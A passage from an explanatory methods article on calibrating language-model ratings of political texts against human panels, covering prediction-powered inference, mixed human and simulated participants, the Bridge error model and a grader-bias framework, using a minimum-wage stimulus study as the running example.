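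About 100 texts were often enough to reach a decision. However, Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when people's alpha is below 0.2, because a model that answers at random can start to pass when alpha drops below 0.1. With individual ratings spread by 1.5 points, the minimum-wage panel's alpha would be about 0.64 over all 84 answers but only 0.23 among answers on one side, which is close to the recommended minimum. Passing the test on all 84 answers would show mainly that the model can tell the sides apart.

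A model can also pass the test overall while failing it for one group of readers. Omar and colleagues tested this with ratings of how safe chatbot conversations were, using 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed with raters drawn from the whole pool, but only one passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. The team could run the test separately for Democrats and Republicans, but it would need at least three ratings of each answer from each party.

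### Correcting an average

Sometimes a team wants an average and doesn't care about individual texts. It might want to know how extreme an AI system's answers in favor of a raise seem on average, across a thousand of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a method for such questions, called prediction-powered inference, in the journal *Science* in 2023. It uses a small calibration set of human ratings to correct the average of many model ratings:

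estimate = average model rating + average of (human rating − model rating)

The estimate is the model's average rating of the texts that only it rated, plus the average difference between human and model ratings in the calibration set. Suppose the model gives a thousand answers an average extremity of 1.9. The team draws 60 more answers at random, and people rate these 0.3 lower than the model does, on average. The estimate is then 1.6. If the calibration set is a random sample of the same kind of answer, the model's average error cancels, even if the team doesn't know what caused it.

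The 42 answers that pass the model's screen aren't such a sample, because the team chose them by their model ratings, but the team can still use them if it weights the data. Suppose the model's ratings are on average 0.1 too high for the 42 kept answers and 0.5 too high for the ten rejected answers that the panel checked. Those ten represent all 42 rejected answers, so each counts 4.2 times. The average error over the pool is then 0.3, whereas an unweighted average of the 52 errors would be 0.18.

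A later version of the method also chooses how much to rely on the model. The estimate becomes the average human rating plus λ times the difference between the model's averages on the remaining texts and on the calibration set. Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the model. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, used this version to calculate how many human labels a study needs. If *n* texts have human ratings, *N* others have only model ratings, and the two kinds of rating correlate at *r*, the best λ multiplies the variance of the human average by:

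1 − *r*² × *N*/(*n* + *N*)

When *N* is much larger than *n*, this is close to 1 − *r*², so human data count for about 1/(1 − *r*²) times as much. In Le Mens and Gallego's test, GPT-4o's correlation with the crowd was 0.92 over all tweets, which would make human data count 6.5 times as much, and 0.68 among Democrats' tweets, which would make them count 1.9 times as much. If the team has only its 84 answers and people rate half of them, these multipliers fall to 1.7 and 1.3.

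The choice of λ matters most for texts on the same side. If the model's typical error is 0.8, the original formula reduces the variance of the average by only 4% for these texts, because the model's errors vary almost as much as the answers. With λ at about 0.5, human data count for twice as much.

The correlations of 0.92 and 0.68 are between GPT-4o's ratings and a crowd's average ratings, so each human label in these calculations is a panel's mean. GPT-4o's correlations with a single person's ratings were 0.70 over all tweets and 0.34 among Democrats' tweets, giving multipliers of 2.0 and 1.1.

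To estimate an average, it is usually better to collect one rating per text on many texts rather than repeated ratings of a few. Suppose a team can afford 600 ratings of answers on one side of an issue. If 30 people rate each of 20 answers, the estimated average for all such answers has a standard error of 0.19, mostly because 20 answers are a small sample. If 600 answers get one rating each, and those ratings are independent, the standard error is 0.07. But a single rating is a poor measure of how extreme a particular answer seems, so the team can't use these ratings to choose stimuli.

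### Why a corrected average can't choose stimuli

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average rating but not the ratings of individual texts. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of calm and heated answers. People rate the calm ones 2.5 and the heated ones 1.0, while the model rates them 1.0 and 2.0. Human ratings are 0.25 higher on average, so adding 0.25 to the model's average of 1.5 gives the correct average of 1.75. Adding it to the individual ratings gives 1.25 for calm answers and 2.25 for heated ones, which are both still wrong by 1.25 and still in the wrong order.

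The method has similar trouble with differences between paired texts, where Chen and colleagues show that the gain depends on how well the model predicts those differences. In Amouyal and colleagues' plausibility test, the correlation was 0.79 for single sentences, which would make human data count 2.7 times as much. For differences within pairs, the correlation was 0.31, which would make human data count only 1.1 times as much.

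A model that gives each answer a single rating can't help estimate the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' ratings, because its rating is the same for both parties and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The model would have to predict each party's ratings separately, and predict the gap well.

### Mixing human and simulated participants

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applied prediction-powered inference to studies of human behavior. A model predicts how participants would respond, and researchers use responses from a smaller group of real participants to correct its predictions. The simulated responses can make an estimate more precise, but they aren't treated as human responses.

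The minimum-wage team could use this design to compare how the two parties see a single answer. The number of people needed would then depend on the correlation between each person's actual rating and the model's prediction for someone with that person's background. If the correlation were 0.3, the team would need 103 people per group instead of 113, a small reduction given that it would require generating thousands of simulated raters. Knowing someone's party, age and education may not be enough to reach even a correlation of 0.3.

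Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, contrast this design with the common practice of checking a model in one setting and then treating its responses as human in another. They cite a replication of 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people. But the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people, so they may be of little use for learning which effects are real.

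The statistical correction treats the human ratings as correct, so the team still has to weight them by party if the panel is unbalanced.

### Modeling the errors

To improve the rating of each text, the team needs to know which texts the model gets wrong. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, developed a statistical model for this, called Bridge. It assumes that people's ratings of a text depend on an underlying score, and that the language model's score is a distorted version of it:

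model's score = *β* × human score + *γ* × feature

Here *β* shows whether the model stretches or compresses the differences that people see. Each feature, such as length or tone, has its own *γ*, which shows how much that feature shifts the model's score when people's judgments don't change. The cutoffs that turn underlying scores into ratings such as +1 and +2 can differ between people and the model.

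To fit Bridge, a researcher first obtains the probability that the language model gives each possible rating, and converts these probabilities into a continuous score. An ordinal regression, a method for outcomes with ordered categories, then estimates *β*, *γ* and the human cutoffs from texts that people have also rated. Rearranging the equation predicts the human score of a new text:

human score = (model's score − *γ* × feature) / *β*

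Unlike a single average correction, a separate correction for calm answers can change the order of the texts. Suppose *β* is 1 and the model scores calm answers 0.8 lower than people do but scores heated answers the same. If a calm answer has a model score of 1.5 and a heated one has 2.0, the corrected scores are 2.3 and 2.0, so the calm answer now ranks higher.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six language models on two collections of chatbot responses. In one, people had rated the quality of each response on a five-level scale, and in the other they had chosen between two responses. When Bridge was fitted on 20 to 320 human labels, the corrected ratings were more accurate than the raw ones. Most of the gain came from adjusting the scale and the cutoffs, without any features. This helps a team with few labels, but such an adjustment can't fix an error about tone, because it is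 the same for calm and heated texts.

They also found that, in the collection of choices between responses, all six models valued length and creativity less than people did, and bold text more. The models came from several developers, so this is further evidence that combining different companies' models can leave a shared error in place. But the evidence is about quality, and readers of political answers may respond to length quite differently.

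The minimum-wage team could include tone, length and the size of the proposed raise or cut as features. It could also include the side an answer takes, and the *γ* for that feature would measure a directional offset. But the team should choose one or two features in advance, because it would have human ratings for only 52 texts. Thirty ratings per text would give 1,560 observations, but tone would still vary across only 52 texts. Maia Polo and colleagues started with 47 features and had thousands of texts.

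A wrong assumption in Bridge can also lead to wrong corrections, as the Bridge paper acknowledges. If the model overrates angry answers against a raise but not angry answers in favor, a single adjustment for anger will be too small for the answers against it and will change answers in favor that needed no correction. The team should therefore fit Bridge on some of the texts and check its predictions on the rest.

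The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has published a related framework called *Skewed Score* for checking automated graders. It uses Bayesian generalized linear models, which are regressions that give a range of plausible values for each effect. The models predict a score, given by either a person or a language model, from characteristics of the grader and the text. The effect of grader type shows whether the language model is generally harsher or more lenient than people. The regression can also estimate how this effect varies with the text's length or with which system wrote it.

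With this framework, a team can answer its main research question and estimate the grader's bias in the same analysis, so that uncertainty about the bias carries over into the result. For example, it could compare the extremity of two AI systems' answers this way. A team choosing stimuli could add an effect for each side of the issue to estimate the directional offset. If the plausible offsets ran from −0.1 to 0.6, the calibration set would be too small to rule out a serious one.

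### When a screen is enough

A model screen with a light human check is enough when an error of one step wouldn't matter. For example, if an experiment compares clear support for a raise with clear opposition, the model with a typical error of 0.8 will put a +2 answer on the wrong side less than 1% of the time. A light check is also enough if the team only wants to discard drafts that are off topic or argue for the wrong side. Both uses depend on people having checked this version of the model on similar texts, and on the team being able to easily replace a good draft that the model discards.

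Even then, researchers have little reason to skip human ratings of the final stimuli, because most of a pretest's cost comes from rating answers that the experiment never uses. Collecting 30 ratings for each of the 14 answers in the graded set means 420 ratings, which would cost about £38 at Le Mens and Gallego's rate.

If the experiment depends on differences between adjacent steps on the scale of extremeness, a human panel has to rate every answer that might be in the final set. Rating only some of them can show how large the model's errors usually are, but not which of two similar answers readers will find more extreme. Comparing groups of readers requires enough raters from each group, even if the model's ratings correlate highly with those of the whole panel.

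A new issue needs a new calibration set because the size and direction of the model's errors could both change. A model may have learned from years of news coverage what counts as a large minimum-wage increase, but have had no similar coverage to learn from for a proposal that appeared last month. The team couldn't detect a change in the errors from its minimum-wage ratings.

When the model version changes, the team needs to compare its ratings with people's again, but may not have to recruit anyone. It can run the new version on answers its panel has already rated, as long as readers' perceptions are unlikely to have shifted since. If the team has published those ratings, the new version may have been trained on them and could reproduce them without being any better at rating new answers. The team can avoid this by keeping some of the rated answers private.
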